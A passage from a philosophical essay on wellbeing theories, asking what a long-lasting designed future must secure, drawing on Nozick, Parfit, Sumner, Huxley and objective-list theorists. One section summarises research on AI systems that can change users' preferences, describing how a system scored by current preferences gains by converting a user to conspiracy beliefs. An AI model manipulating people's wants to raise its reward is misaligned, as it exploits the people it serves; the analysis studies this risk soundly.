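De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. There is plenty of evidence for this bias in ordinary choices. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other. Only about 10 per cent did, although many must have received the one they liked less. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

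Status quo bias would explain why far more people would stay in a machine than enter one. It would also explain the Monaco result, in which half the students turned down a life that was real and sounded more pleasant, though both hedonists and people who value reality should want it. With only 24 students, however, the true proportion could be from about 30 to 70 per cent. Another difficulty, raised by Basil Smith in 2011, is that anyone who left the machine would lose all their relationships. It is not obviously irrational for a man to prefer staying with his wife, even a simulated one, to being rich among strangers.

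Weijers tried to measure status quo bias by changing one feature of the case at a time. The machine was about 40 percentage points more popular in Boris's case than in Nozick's. Of these points, 12 came from splitting Boris's past between the machine and reality, 12 from having people choose for a stranger, and 16 from removing other distractions. People may be less attached to the status quo when they choose for someone else, so the bias could account for as many as 24 of the 40 points, though probably fewer.

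Status quo bias also cannot explain why 87 per cent would stay in the machine to avoid prison but only 50 per cent to avoid Monaco, since the status quo is the same in both cases. Rowland suggests that many people think reality is good for them but that pleasure is better. Such people could, without being hedonists, choose the machine for Boris when it would make him much happier. About 45 per cent of Weijers's students still chose reality for Boris, which is hard to reconcile with hedonism if they understood the question.

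Rowland's own result is also hard to attribute to status quo bias, because Boris has spent equal time in both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gives up no pleasure by choosing reality, so even someone who thinks hedonism is probably true should choose it in case reality matters in itself. The survey therefore doesn't measure how much pleasure people would give up for reality, although most of them said that it matters in itself. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, suspect that judgements like these are really moral ones, because only a real life can help other people.

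Weijers's latest comparison suggests that people value reality partly because their friends are in it. Respondents started in reality in both versions, so status quo bias should have been about equally strong, but the machine was 26 points more popular in the version where everyone they knew had gone. A hedonist could say that they were just trying to avoid loneliness.

Together, the surveys are evidence against the view that most people are hedonists, but they also suggest that many people would give up living in reality for a large enough gain in happiness. If those people are right, a future spent in experience machines could still be very good for its inhabitants, though not as good as an equally happy future in the real world.

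People born in such a future would be in the position of De Brigard's students, not Nozick's readers. If status quo bias is strong, most of them might vote to stay whatever life was like outside, so their vote would be poor evidence of which life was better for them.

Founders could also make people happier without deceiving them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. The proportion of participants who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. David Pearce's proposal to raise everyone's baseline happiness resembles the pill more than the machine, so the worry about losing touch with reality does not count against it.

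### Being pleased about things

In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Fred Feldman defends a form of hedonism in which pleasure is an attitude that need not come with a pleasant sensation. For example, a mother with a headache can be pleased that her son has arrived safely. On Feldman's basic view, a life goes better the more the one living it is pleased about things for their own sake.

Adaptation seems less of a threat to this kind of pleasure. A man may still be pleased that he lives by the sea long after the view has stopped thrilling him. But if he hasn't thought about the sea for a year, it is doubtful whether he has been taking pleasure in it.

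A population designed to be content would pass this test easily. Even the minds in uniform bliss would pass if they could be pleased about their own sensations, and designers could make more complicated beings who were delighted that their walls were grey. Feldman also considers a version in which pleasure counts for more when people are pleased about something true. This would reduce the value of the experience machine, where a user may be pleased about a novel she never wrote. It would not reduce the value of delight in the grey walls, because the walls really are grey. Discounting that delight would require the claim that some things deserve delight more than others, which relies on a standard of value beyond how happy people are.

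### Being satisfied with life as a whole

On life satisfaction accounts, a person is happy if she judges that her life as a whole is going well by her own standards. A mind in uniform bliss would fail this test because it has no concept of its life as a whole. A baby would also fail, however much it was enjoying itself, and this is a serious objection to treating life satisfaction as the whole of wellbeing.

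Life satisfaction accounts fare better on the evidence about adaptation, since the lottery winners stayed more satisfied with their lives. But a person can become more satisfied because her life improves or because her standards fall, and a simple life satisfaction account treats the two as equally good. Founders could raise people to believe that a warm room and enough soup make an excellent life, and people who had both might then be satisfied for a million years.

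It is also unclear how to add up satisfaction over time, because people seldom judge their lives as a whole. If satisfaction counts only while someone is making that judgement, the time a woman spends happily absorbed in her work adds nothing to her total. If it counts whenever she would judge her life favourably if asked, a future could score very highly even though its inhabitants hardly ever felt happy.

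### Sumner's authentic happiness

In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher Wayne Sumner argues that wellbeing consists in authentic happiness, which he defines as informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life. He requires that the satisfaction be informed and autonomous to try to rule out contentment that rests on ignorance or manipulation.

To be informed, a person only needs to know the facts that would change how she felt about her life. The deceived wife fails this test if learning the truth would devastate her. Many users of an experience machine would fail it too, but a user who wouldn't mind learning that the novel she thought she had written did not exist would pass. Designers could make a whole population that would stay content even after learning exactly how and why someone had made them so. More thorough design would make the test easier for them to pass.

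Autonomy is a harder test. Sumner requires people to judge their lives by their own standards, not ones instilled by indoctrination or oppression. If this rules out every standard that someone else deliberately chose, no designed population could be authentically happy, however varied and interesting its members' lives were. The same rule would cast doubt on the happiness of ordinary children, whose parents deliberately teach them what to value.

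On a more plausible reading, people must be able to question the standards they start with, learn about other ways of living, and change their minds. A population designed to be incapable of doubt would fail this test, but designed people who could reconsider and still liked their lives would pass, even if those lives seemed narrow to us. Founders who accepted this account could not guarantee that everyone would be content, because people who can reconsider may decide that they dislike the order they live under.

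## What must a fixed future secure if getting what one wants counts?

On the preference satisfaction view, a fixed future is good for its inhabitants to the extent that they get what they want. Fading pleasure is not a problem in itself, since people can still want what no longer thrills them. But founders could meet this standard just by giving people wants that are easy to satisfy. Some philosophers would count only well-informed preferences, or only preferences about life as a whole, but sufficiently thorough founders could engineer those too. Others look at how a preference arose. This is more promising, but they disagree about which influences are acceptable, and mathematical work on AI systems that can change people's preferences suggests that no simple rule will determine which ones are.

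### Actual, informed and global preferences

The simplest version of the view counts everything a person actually wants. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, objects that this includes too much. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to be dying, and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never meets him again or hears of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life better, so he suggests counting only desires about one's own life. That restriction may leave out desires that matter. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, gives the example of a sports fan whose team wins, which seems good for the fan although the match is not about his life.

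People may also want something only because they are mistaken. A thirsty hiker may want to drink from a clear stream because she doesn't know there is a dead sheep in the water upstream. Informed versions of the view therefore count what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. In a fixed future, these versions would discount people's devotion to a ruler if they loved him only because they falsely believed he had ended a plague.

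But information does not remove every strange want. Parfit discusses a man, invented by John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man knows he could do important work in mathematics and still prefers to count grass, so on the informed version counting grass could be the better life for him. Founders could get round the information requirement, and Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed, by creating a whole population like him. It is also unclear how much information to require, because someone who vividly understood every possible life might have little in common with the person whose good we were trying to work out.

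Parfit favours counting only global preferences, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Wanting to be a non-smoker is a global preference, unlike wanting a cigarette now. He imagines a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up every satisfied desire, the endless life eventually has the higher total. Parfit thinks the fifty years would be better, and that he would probably prefer them whichever life he was leading.

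Heathwood is not convinced, because a life that lasts twice as long and is 95 per cent as good at every moment seems better than the original, and the same step can be repeated. After about 90 steps, each moment is only 1 per cent as good as at the start, yet if every step was an improvement, the last life must be better than the first. Founders choosing between short, brilliant lives and endless mild contentment would have to decide which part of this reasoning to give up.

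### Founders and inhabitants

An order that keeps to its value specification gives the founders something they wanted, even if they died long ago. Parfit thinks that fulfilling such a desire can benefit the dead. He imagines an exiled father whose children's lives go badly, partly because of how he raised them, though he never learns of it. The father wanted above all to be a successful parent, so his own life has gone worse, and Parfit thinks it makes no difference if the children's troubles start after his death. By the same reasoning, a founder who spent her life building a lasting order would benefit from its survival, but someone who merely hoped that distant strangers would do well would not benefit if they did. Heathwood describes a rival proposal from Mark Overvold, on which desires about anything that could happen after a person's death don't count toward that person's well-being.

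Even if Parfit is right, the inhabitants would vastly outnumber the founders. A fixed order could fulfill its founders' wishes for a million years without giving anyone living under it what they wanted.

Judging the inhabitants' lives by the founders' tastes would also be a mistake. Heathwood imagines someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if he did. If only his actual preferences count, his usual dull dinner is better for him. Founders who dislike the customs of the distant future may be in the same position. Heathwood and Parfit therefore judge each possible life by the preferences the person would have in it.

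We then compare two lives by asking which would satisfy stronger desires in the person living it. Parfit's example is a choice between going to a party and reading *King Lear* at home. He wouldn't regret either, but he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have stayed in, so reading gives him the better evening. This means someone can be glad of her life from beginning to end and still have been better off with a different life.

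This way of comparing lives has the uncomfortable consequence that a life you don't want now could be better for you than your present one. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. You can never go back, but a drug will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your family. You will then get far more of what you want than you would in your present life. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for him, though he would refuse it and does not think refusing would be irrational.

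The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a hypothetical offer of a similar pill to a philosopher called Arneson. He loves Sam, his family, his work and mountain biking, and would be very well off without the pill. If only the amount of satisfaction counts, even a small gain would be a reason for him to take it. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same preference can be bad for a person judged from one time in her life and good for her judged from another, which offers a way to accept both reactions.

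People born under a fixed order would have no earlier life to miss, which makes the change seem less cruel. But the order is also easier to impose on them because, unlike an existing person who receives the billionaire's offer, they cannot refuse before they are born.

### Changing the wants instead of the world

The central problem for this account comes from a short argument:

1. A person's want is satisfied when the world matches it.
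2. Founders can produce a match by changing the world or by changing the want.
3. Changing the world may take resources in every generation, and some wants conflict. For instance, not everyone can have the highest rank.
4. Shaping the wants of people who don't yet exist may cost little, especially if designers can copy a mind that already wants the right things.
5. An institution that has to satisfy people as cheaply as possible will therefore often change what they want.

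Suppose each member of an ordinary population wants ten things, including friends, children, interesting work and an explanation of how the universe began, and gets eight of them. Each member of a designed population wants only a warm room and enough soup, and gets both. Which group is better off depends on how we count. For the last two rows of the table, we give every want in the ordinary population a strength of 5 and subtract the strength of unsatisfied wants from that of satisfied ones.

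| What we count | Ordinary: eight of ten wants | Designed: both of two wants | Who is better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wants satisfied | 80% | 100% | Designed |
| Number satisfied | 8 | 2 | Ordinary |
| Number unsatisfied | 2 | 0 | Designed |
| Strength, if designed wants are also 5 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 | Ordinary |
| Strength, if designed wants are 20 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 | Designed |

Founders could exploit any of these methods. If the share of satisfied wants counts, they could create people who want very little. If only unsatisfied wants count, people who wanted nothing would be as well off as anyone could be. If the number of satisfied wants counts, founders could make people want each of a million pebbles to stay exactly where it is, even though this method seems to favour richer lives. If the strength of satisfied wants counts, they could make people crave soup more intensely.

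The preference satisfaction view can't judge the ordinary population better off on the grounds that its members have friends and children while the designed people have soup. The designed people don't want friends or children, and on this view friendship benefits only those who want it or would want it if they knew enough.

### Parfit's addict

Parfit's best-known objection to adding up desires uses a case of addiction. Someone injects you with a drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You always have plenty, and neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, as long as you take the dose within an hour. You would rather not be addicted, but the inconvenience is small, so you regret it only mildly.

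Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your regret counts for 2 a day. Over forty years, or about 14,600 mornings, you gain 146,000 from the doses and lose 29,200 from the regret. If every desire counts, the injection has greatly improved your life. Parfit finds this implausible. Each dose only removes a desire that you would not have had without the drug.

Parfit considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony wants it to stop and would prefer not to have this desire. If we ignored her desire, we would have to conclude that agony was not bad for her. Parfit prefers to count only global preferences. If someone injects you with an addictive drug, you would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this view the injection makes your life worse, however many doses you get.

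Parfit's solution would protect inhabitants who disliked the cravings that founders had given them, but not those whose founders had also made them approve of those cravings. Addicts might think that a life without the drug would be wasted, and go on thinking so after learning all about it. Their global preferences, which concern their lives as a whole, would then favour the addiction, so the solution would no longer give the answer Parfit wanted.

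Heathwood doubts that the original case is possible. It is hard to see how someone could strongly want a dose, know she was getting it, and still want it while it happened, yet feel no pleasure. On Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the doses are pleasant, the addict is like someone who craves coffee every morning and always has some in the cupboard, which doesn't seem bad at all.

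His reply works fairly well for people like us. But it makes the case a weaker example of the good of getting what one wants, because a hedonist would say the coffee drinker benefits from the pleasure. The reply might also fail for digital minds, if some of them could have strong wants without being conscious. Such minds would feel no pleasure from their dose, and filling the future with them for the sake of their satisfied wants would be very strange.

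### Sour grapes

An adaptive preference is one a person forms by adjusting their wants to their options. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster takes the idea from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thinks this happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. It therefore differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Buddhist might.

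Elster has two objections to a morality that aims only to satisfy desires. First, it seems wrong to say that the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes just because he has stopped wanting them. Second, if people's preferences adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so an instruction to satisfy them would give no guidance. This problem would be disastrous for a value specification, because an institution that had to satisfy its inhabitants' preferences could do anything as long as it gave them time to adjust.

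The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply the idea to poverty and the position of women. People who have learned to expect little may ask for little, so a government that relied on their stated wants might conclude that the most deprived needed the least help. Sen and Nussbaum are less concerned than Elster with the psychological process. They object that adaptive preferences lead people away from things that are good for them and hold back social reform. (Nussbaum's remedy is a list of capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do and be.)

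But adapting is often sensible. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to want to teach is not obviously making a mistake, and she will probably live better than if she spent thirty years wishing she could perform. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and he separates good ones from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. This test gives a plausible answer about the dancer, but it is hard to say how much reflection is enough. People can approve of inconsistent preferences after reflecting briefly, but nobody could meet a requirement to know everything relevant about the alternatives.

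Ben Colburn has argued that preferences are defective if they were formed through covert influences, ones that people don't notice. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with such preferences. A man may love the sea because of holidays he took as a toddler and no longer remembers, but not knowing why he loves it hardly makes his walks on the beach worth less to him.

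Philosophers often treat adaptive preferences as a reason to revise their theories of what is good for people. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey says he thinks this focus on adaptation is misplaced. Suppose two women both want to spend their lives scrubbing the same floor, one because she never had another option and the other because of a quirk of temperament. If it is a poor life for the first woman, it is probably a poor life for the second too, so something other than adaptation must explain why.

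The case of designed inhabitants supports Dorsey's suspicion. In Elster's sense, a preference is adaptive when someone stops wanting what they can't have, as the fox did with the grapes. People designed to want only soup never wanted anything else, so their preferences are not adaptive. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong in their lives needs another explanation.

### *Brave New World*

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society in which nearly everyone gets what they want. The World State grows embryos in bottles and sorts them into castes, from the clever Alphas to the Epsilons, whom it deprives of oxygen so they can do only simple work. Recorded voices teach sleeping children to be glad of their caste. Adults have steady work, plenty of sex, and a drug called soma for bad days. The director of the hatchery explains that all conditioning aims to make people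 like what they will have to do anyway.

If only actual preferences count, the Epsilons are doing well. Information might not change the verdict, since an Epsilon who learned what had happened to him could still prefer his own life to the worries of an Alpha. Global preferences are no better, because the voices in the night have taught him to approve of his life as a whole. (He may not be able to think about his life as a whole, in which case the global version has nothing to count.)

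The embryo that became an Epsilon could have become an Alpha, with stronger and more varied desires. On Parfit's way of comparing lives, the loss of oxygen harmed him if life as an Alpha would have satisfied his desires better, even though he is glad to be what he is. We would have to know how satisfied he would have been as an Alpha, and misfits appear among the Alphas. But the preference satisfaction view can at least recognise that a contented person has lost something.

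This argument would not apply to inhabitants whom a future's designers had planned from the beginning. An Epsilon began as an embryo that could have had another life. But if designers had created a mind from scratch to want only simple work, a mind with wider wants would arguably have been someone else, so the first mind missed no better life.

The purpose of the conditioning gives another reason for suspicion. Nurses in the novel use alarm bells and electric shocks to make babies of the low Delta caste hate books, because reading might make them think, and flowers, because people who merely love nature do not buy enough. The babies will grow up satisfied, but their designers chose their tastes to promote stability and consumption. If a kinder order had chosen the same tastes for the babies' own sake, their lives would be neither better nor worse on the simplest version of the view. The motive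 matters more as evidence of whether the tastes are good for them, because designers are less likely to benefit people when they are not trying to.

### When is approval evidence?

All approval has causes outside a person's control, so conditioning alone does not disqualify the approval of the World State's citizens. A more useful test is whether they would have approved even if the social order had been bad for them.

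Suppose that 90 per cent of people who grow up under a good order would endorse it, compared with 30 per cent of those who grow up under a bad one. A person's endorsement is then three times as likely under a good order, so it is useful evidence that the order is good. But if conditioning makes 99 per cent of people endorse either kind of order, endorsement is equally likely under both and is no evidence that the order is good, even if it continues for a million years.

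This test needs a standard for judging an order bad other than its inhabitants' disapproval. The simplest version of the preference satisfaction view leaves hardly any room for one. If people want the order they live under, they are getting something they want, and that counts in the order's favour whatever caused the want. On the informed version, endorsement is evidence of what people would prefer if they knew more, so it can be mistaken. An inhabitant's approval would then count for more if she knew how others had lived, had been able to try some alternatives, and could criticise the order without punishment.

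By these standards, the most credible approval of the system in Huxley's novel comes from Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers. He has read the forbidden books, was once a gifted scientist, and chose to help run the system rather than go into exile on an island. Most citizens don't know that any alternative exists. But Mond has power and privileges that an Epsilon lacks, so his approval is poor evidence about an Epsilon's life.

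Disagreement can also be a good sign. If some people raised under an order come to dislike it, then being raised under it does not guarantee approval, so the approval of the others counts for more. The World State in *Brave New World* sends such people to islands. The majority that remains is more united, but partly because the dissenters are gone.

### Systems that can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the same problem mathematically. They are concerned with AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to people's preferences. Developers usually represent a person's preferences by a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, and assume that it never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs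 and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. Its total score over H steps is:

total = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is what the system does, and R_θ is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give the result. The sum has no definite value until someone decides which θ to use at each step.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first hates them and gives the system −100 for showing him one. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who gives +100 for each one after that. Doing nothing scores 0. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him breaks even after two steps and is the best policy over any longer period. If every step is scored by his original preferences, the best policy is to leave him alone.

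Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose scores count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It ignores earlier objections, so any manipulation that works is fine |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can entrench old preferences or make the later person miserable |
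| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on this, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | It may leave the system unable to do much |
| Myopic reward | The person's, looking only one step ahead | It can favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
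| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state the person could reach | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

The privileged state could be an idealised one, in which the person knows more and thinks more clearly. ParetoUD allows a policy only if the person would score it at least as highly as inaction in every state they could reach. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that cannot be improved for one state without making it worse for another. No action passes for Bob, because the original Bob doesn't want the conspiracy theories and the Bob who believes them does, so the system must leave him alone.

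"Reward lock-in" can occur when a system uses initial reward, meaning the preferences a person had when the system learned them. Suppose Bob already believes certain theories at that point. The system will keep showing them to him, and if he stops believing them, it will try to restore his belief even though he no longer wants this. Asking him again at intervals may not help, because while he believes the theories he will ask for more of the same. Unlike the lock-in of a civilisation, this concerns one person and need not last long, but regular votes in a fixed future could have the same weakness. If the fixed order keeps producing people who approve of it, they will renew it at each vote.

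Initial reward does not even reliably preserve the initial preferences. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that follows his original ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him one, even though each step then scores −10 by his new preferences. Founders who fixed their own ideal of a good life could likewise keep people in lives they hate, if that ideal had changed what those people want.

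Under real-time reward, a long enough planning horizon can justify almost any initial loss from changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the system's long-run average reward could be higher after the change than the best it could get without it, every optimal policy will make the change when the planning horizon is long enough. Suppose that altering a population's wants reduces satisfaction by 1,000 units once and adds 1 unit every year. An institution that planned for a century would leave people alone, while one that planned for a million years would gain 999,000 units by changing them.

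The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows exactly what people want and how their wants will change. This strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between objectives remains difficult even with that knowledge. ParetoUD would pose a further problem for founders because it compares each policy with doing nothing, and it is unclear what doing nothing would mean when founders decide what kind of people will exist.

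Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same scores can make the influence seem welcome. Suppose Bob is a boy who hates his first piano lesson and then comes to love playing. Most people would want his parents to keep him in lessons. Since the scores are identical in both stories, they can't explain why the lessons are acceptable and the conspiracy theories are not.

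As a possible remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to let people score changes in their own preferences. Bob might welcome a change of mind that came from reading good evidence and object to one that came from a system trying to keep him watching. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their work, agrees that caution alone is not enough, because a rule that has to satisfy every possible set of preferences becomes trivial without some standard for judging how preferences change. It also criticises their model for leaving out the different layers of people's values.

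But founders could also design people's preferences about change, so that inhabitants were happy for the institution to adjust them at any time. To object to that, we would need a reason to prefer some changes to others regardless of what the people being changed think. Most parents who insist on piano lessons have such a reason, since they believe being able to play is worth something even to a child who doesn't yet want it.

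## What must a fixed future secure if some things are good whatever anyone feels?

On the objective list view, some things are good for people whether or not they like them. Being able to play the piano could be good for someone even if she never comes to enjoy it. A fixed future is then good for its inhabitants to the extent that they have the things on the list. Getting used to a friend doesn't make the friendship worth less, so adaptation reduces the value of a fixed future much less than it would if only happiness counted. Founders also couldn't secure a good future by designing people who want only soup, because soup isn't one of the listed goods. But the inhabitants might have every listed good and care about none of them. Philosophers have responded by listing goods that nobody can have without caring about something, or by counting goods only when people enjoy them, and both responses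 make adaptation matter again. Many lists also include autonomy, which people can have under an order they can't change, but some ways of keeping the order unchanged would take it away.

### What goes on the list

Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, describes a version of objective list theory in which the listed goods share no deeper feature that explains why they benefit people. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, tests a candidate for the list by imagining two lives that are as similar as possible except that one contains more of it. If that life seems better for the person living it, and no other good explains the difference, the candidate goes on the list.

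Suppose an amateur detective spends her last five years on an unsolved case and dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved it. If she had been right, her life would have felt the same. Anyone who thinks her life would still have gone better for her must accept that achievement or knowledge is good for people in itself.

Hooker's method leads him to five goods: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. An achievement is more significant if it is difficult and takes sustained effort. Knowledge is more important if it explains a lot, so the basic truths of biology count for more than a team's batting averages from 33 years ago.

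Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes similar tests but a different list. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, compiles a typical list from several in the literature but later rejects it.

| Good | Hooker | Fletcher | Typical list, from Fanciullo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure or happiness | Yes | Yes, as two items | Yes |
| Friendship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
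| Achievement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes | No | No |
| Virtue | No | Yes | No |
| Self-respect | No | Yes | No |
| Aesthetic experience | Not as a separate item | No | Yes |
| Life, play, rational activity, religion | No | No | Yes |

The lists agree only on friendship and on pleasure or happiness. Hooker tentatively leaves out virtue because we feel sorry for people without friends but not for people who behave badly. Fletcher suggests that listing knowledge might count the same benefit twice, since knowing something may be good for a person only when she has succeeded in finding out what she wanted to know or has used her mind well. He hasn't tested autonomy or the appreciation of beauty, so his list may be incomplete.

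These disagreements, ordinary among philosophers, would have large consequences in a value specification. Founders who fixed Fletcher's list as it stands would have no reason to protect autonomy for its own sake, and the omission would last as long as the order did.

Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, partly a response to the low expectations of deprived people, has ten headings, including bodily health, play, relationships with other people, and control over one's political and material surroundings. Her test is whether people are able to have these things. Someone who fasts has the capability to be well nourished, while someone who is starving doesn't. Nussbaum offers the list as a minimum that every society owes its members, not as a full account of a good life. A fixed order could meet her standard even if hardly anyone used these capabilities, whereas Hooker and Fletcher require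 that people actually have friends and achieve things.

### Perfectionism

Critics object that such lists are arbitrary, because nothing explains why these items are on them. Fletcher replies that hedonists can't give an informative explanation of why pleasure is good either, and that explanation has to stop somewhere in every theory.

Perfectionists go a step further and explain why some things are good whatever anyone feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a thing is good for a being because it develops that being's nature. If humans are by nature creatures who reason and live together, knowledge and friendship are good for them. Aristotle, for example, argued that the human good lies in reasoning well, because reasoning is what humans characteristically do.

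Being an excellent example of one's kind is not obviously good for oneself. A soldier who dies at twenty to save his unit may be a fine human being, but he has given up sixty years of life. A perfectionist can say that the soldier's virtue benefits him too, but has to show that it benefits him enough to make up for those years.

### Familiar goods

A woman born in the 400th century of a fixed order might understand how stars burn, as everyone she knows does, and not have thought about it since school. If only happiness counts, this knowledge does her no good now. But if important knowledge is good for people whatever they feel about it, it benefits her as much as it would someone who found it thrilling, though that person would also have the pleasure of the thrill.

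If some things are good whatever anyone feels, a fixed future is also easier to monitor. An institution could test directly whether people understood their world or were free to change jobs, without having to rely on their ratings of their own happiness. Friendship would be harder to check, since two people who meet every week may not like each other.

Listed goods can still add less over time for a reason unrelated to feelings. Hooker thinks each kind of good benefits a person less the more of it her life already contains. A first friendship would benefit an accomplished hermit far more than a fiftieth would benefit someone popular. If this holds over very long lives, a 10,000-year-old woman's latest achievement might add almost nothing to her wellbeing, even if it delighted her as much as her first. A future of successive generations avoids this because every child starts with no achievements.

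Hooker's claim also implies that founders should provide a mixture of goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on an objective list view, their future of "happiness machines" might lose almost everything of value, even if its inhabitants were blissful.

### Every good on the list, and nobody interested

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton objected to accounts of this kind. He argued that what is good for a person must be something she would find attractive to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware. Denying this would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family manipulates her, and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to tell Ann that all three are good for her anyway.

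In a fixed future, everyone could be healthy and well educated, have useful work, and spend every evening in company, yet take no interest in any of it. They might go to concerts only because they were scheduled, and not mind if the concerts stopped. An account on which these people are doing very well seems to leave out how they feel about their own lives.

Fletcher would deny that these people have everything on his list. Every good on it includes a pro-attitude, such as affection, desire or approval. Nobody can be friends with a person she doesn't care about, or achieve something without aiming at it. The indifferent inhabitants therefore have companions but no friends. Fletcher concedes that a list made up only of social roles, kinds of work or types of community would be alienating, since a person could have all of those and loathe them. This matters to founders because an institution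 can assign people roles and dinner companions much more easily than it can give them friends. After centuries of administration, a specification that began with friendship might secure only dinner companions.

His argument is less convincing for achievement, because a person can aim at something without caring about it. Fanciullo discusses a man, invented by Warren Quinn, who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but finds nothing appealing in doing so. Someone in the indifferent future might likewise solve a difficult mathematics problem because it was her turn. Fanciullo therefore proposes that a thing can be good for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling. The feeling need not be about the good as such. A man who sees no point in friendship could still benefit from his friends if he has enjoyed their company. Knowledge and religion fail the test, since a person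 can have either and feel nothing.

Goods that partly consist of feelings are more vulnerable to adaptation than goods that don't. If friendship requires affection, it can end because two people have grown too used to each other. Such goods are probably still less vulnerable than pleasure. Two friends who have eaten together every week for forty years may find the meals unexciting and still be distraught at the thought of losing each other.

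Hooker, by contrast, accepts that people can benefit from things they don't appreciate. He imagines a woman who resents a relationship she did not choose, and only years later sees that it was one of the most significant things in her life. Her distress was bad for her, but Hooker thinks the relationship benefited her all along, and would have even if she had never changed her mind.

Many people will agree about this woman, but perhaps only because she does change her mind. In the indifferent future nobody changes their mind, so there is less reason to believe in the hidden benefit. Ann's case doesn't refute Hooker either, because a manipulative family is not a good relationship by anyone's standards. A fairer test would be someone who is indifferent to her kind and loving family, and it is much less clear that such a family does her no good.

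List theorists can also reply that their rivals have the same problem. Fletcher describes an ascetic who tries to avoid pleasure because he fears that it will corrupt his soul. If he feels some anyway, a hedonist has to say that it is good for him, whatever he thinks of it. Alwood (2023) argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory must allow that people can be alienated from their own interests. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people must value a thing before it can benefit them. But the comparison doesn't help much with the people in the indifferent future, because the ascetic feels the pleasure, while they feel nothing about what they have.

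A related complaint is that objective-list theories of wellbeing are elitist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so a person can believe that opera is good for people who hate it and still oppose making anyone go. In a fixed future, it would be harder to separate believing that something is good for people from forcing it on them. If the value specification included opera but set no limit on how to promote it, an institution would have a reason to make people attend.

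### Goods that count only when people enjoy them

A hybrid view combines a list of objective goods with a requirement that people respond to them. Derek Parfit suggested that knowledge or love is good for a person when she takes pleasure in it, though either may be worth nothing without pleasure, as may pleasure in many other things. Robert Adams developed a similar view in 1999, which PhilPapers summarizes as the view that wellbeing consists in "enjoyment of the excellent". Shelly Kagan holds that wellbeing is the enjoyment of objective goods, so these goods add nothing to a person's wellbeing unless she enjoys them.

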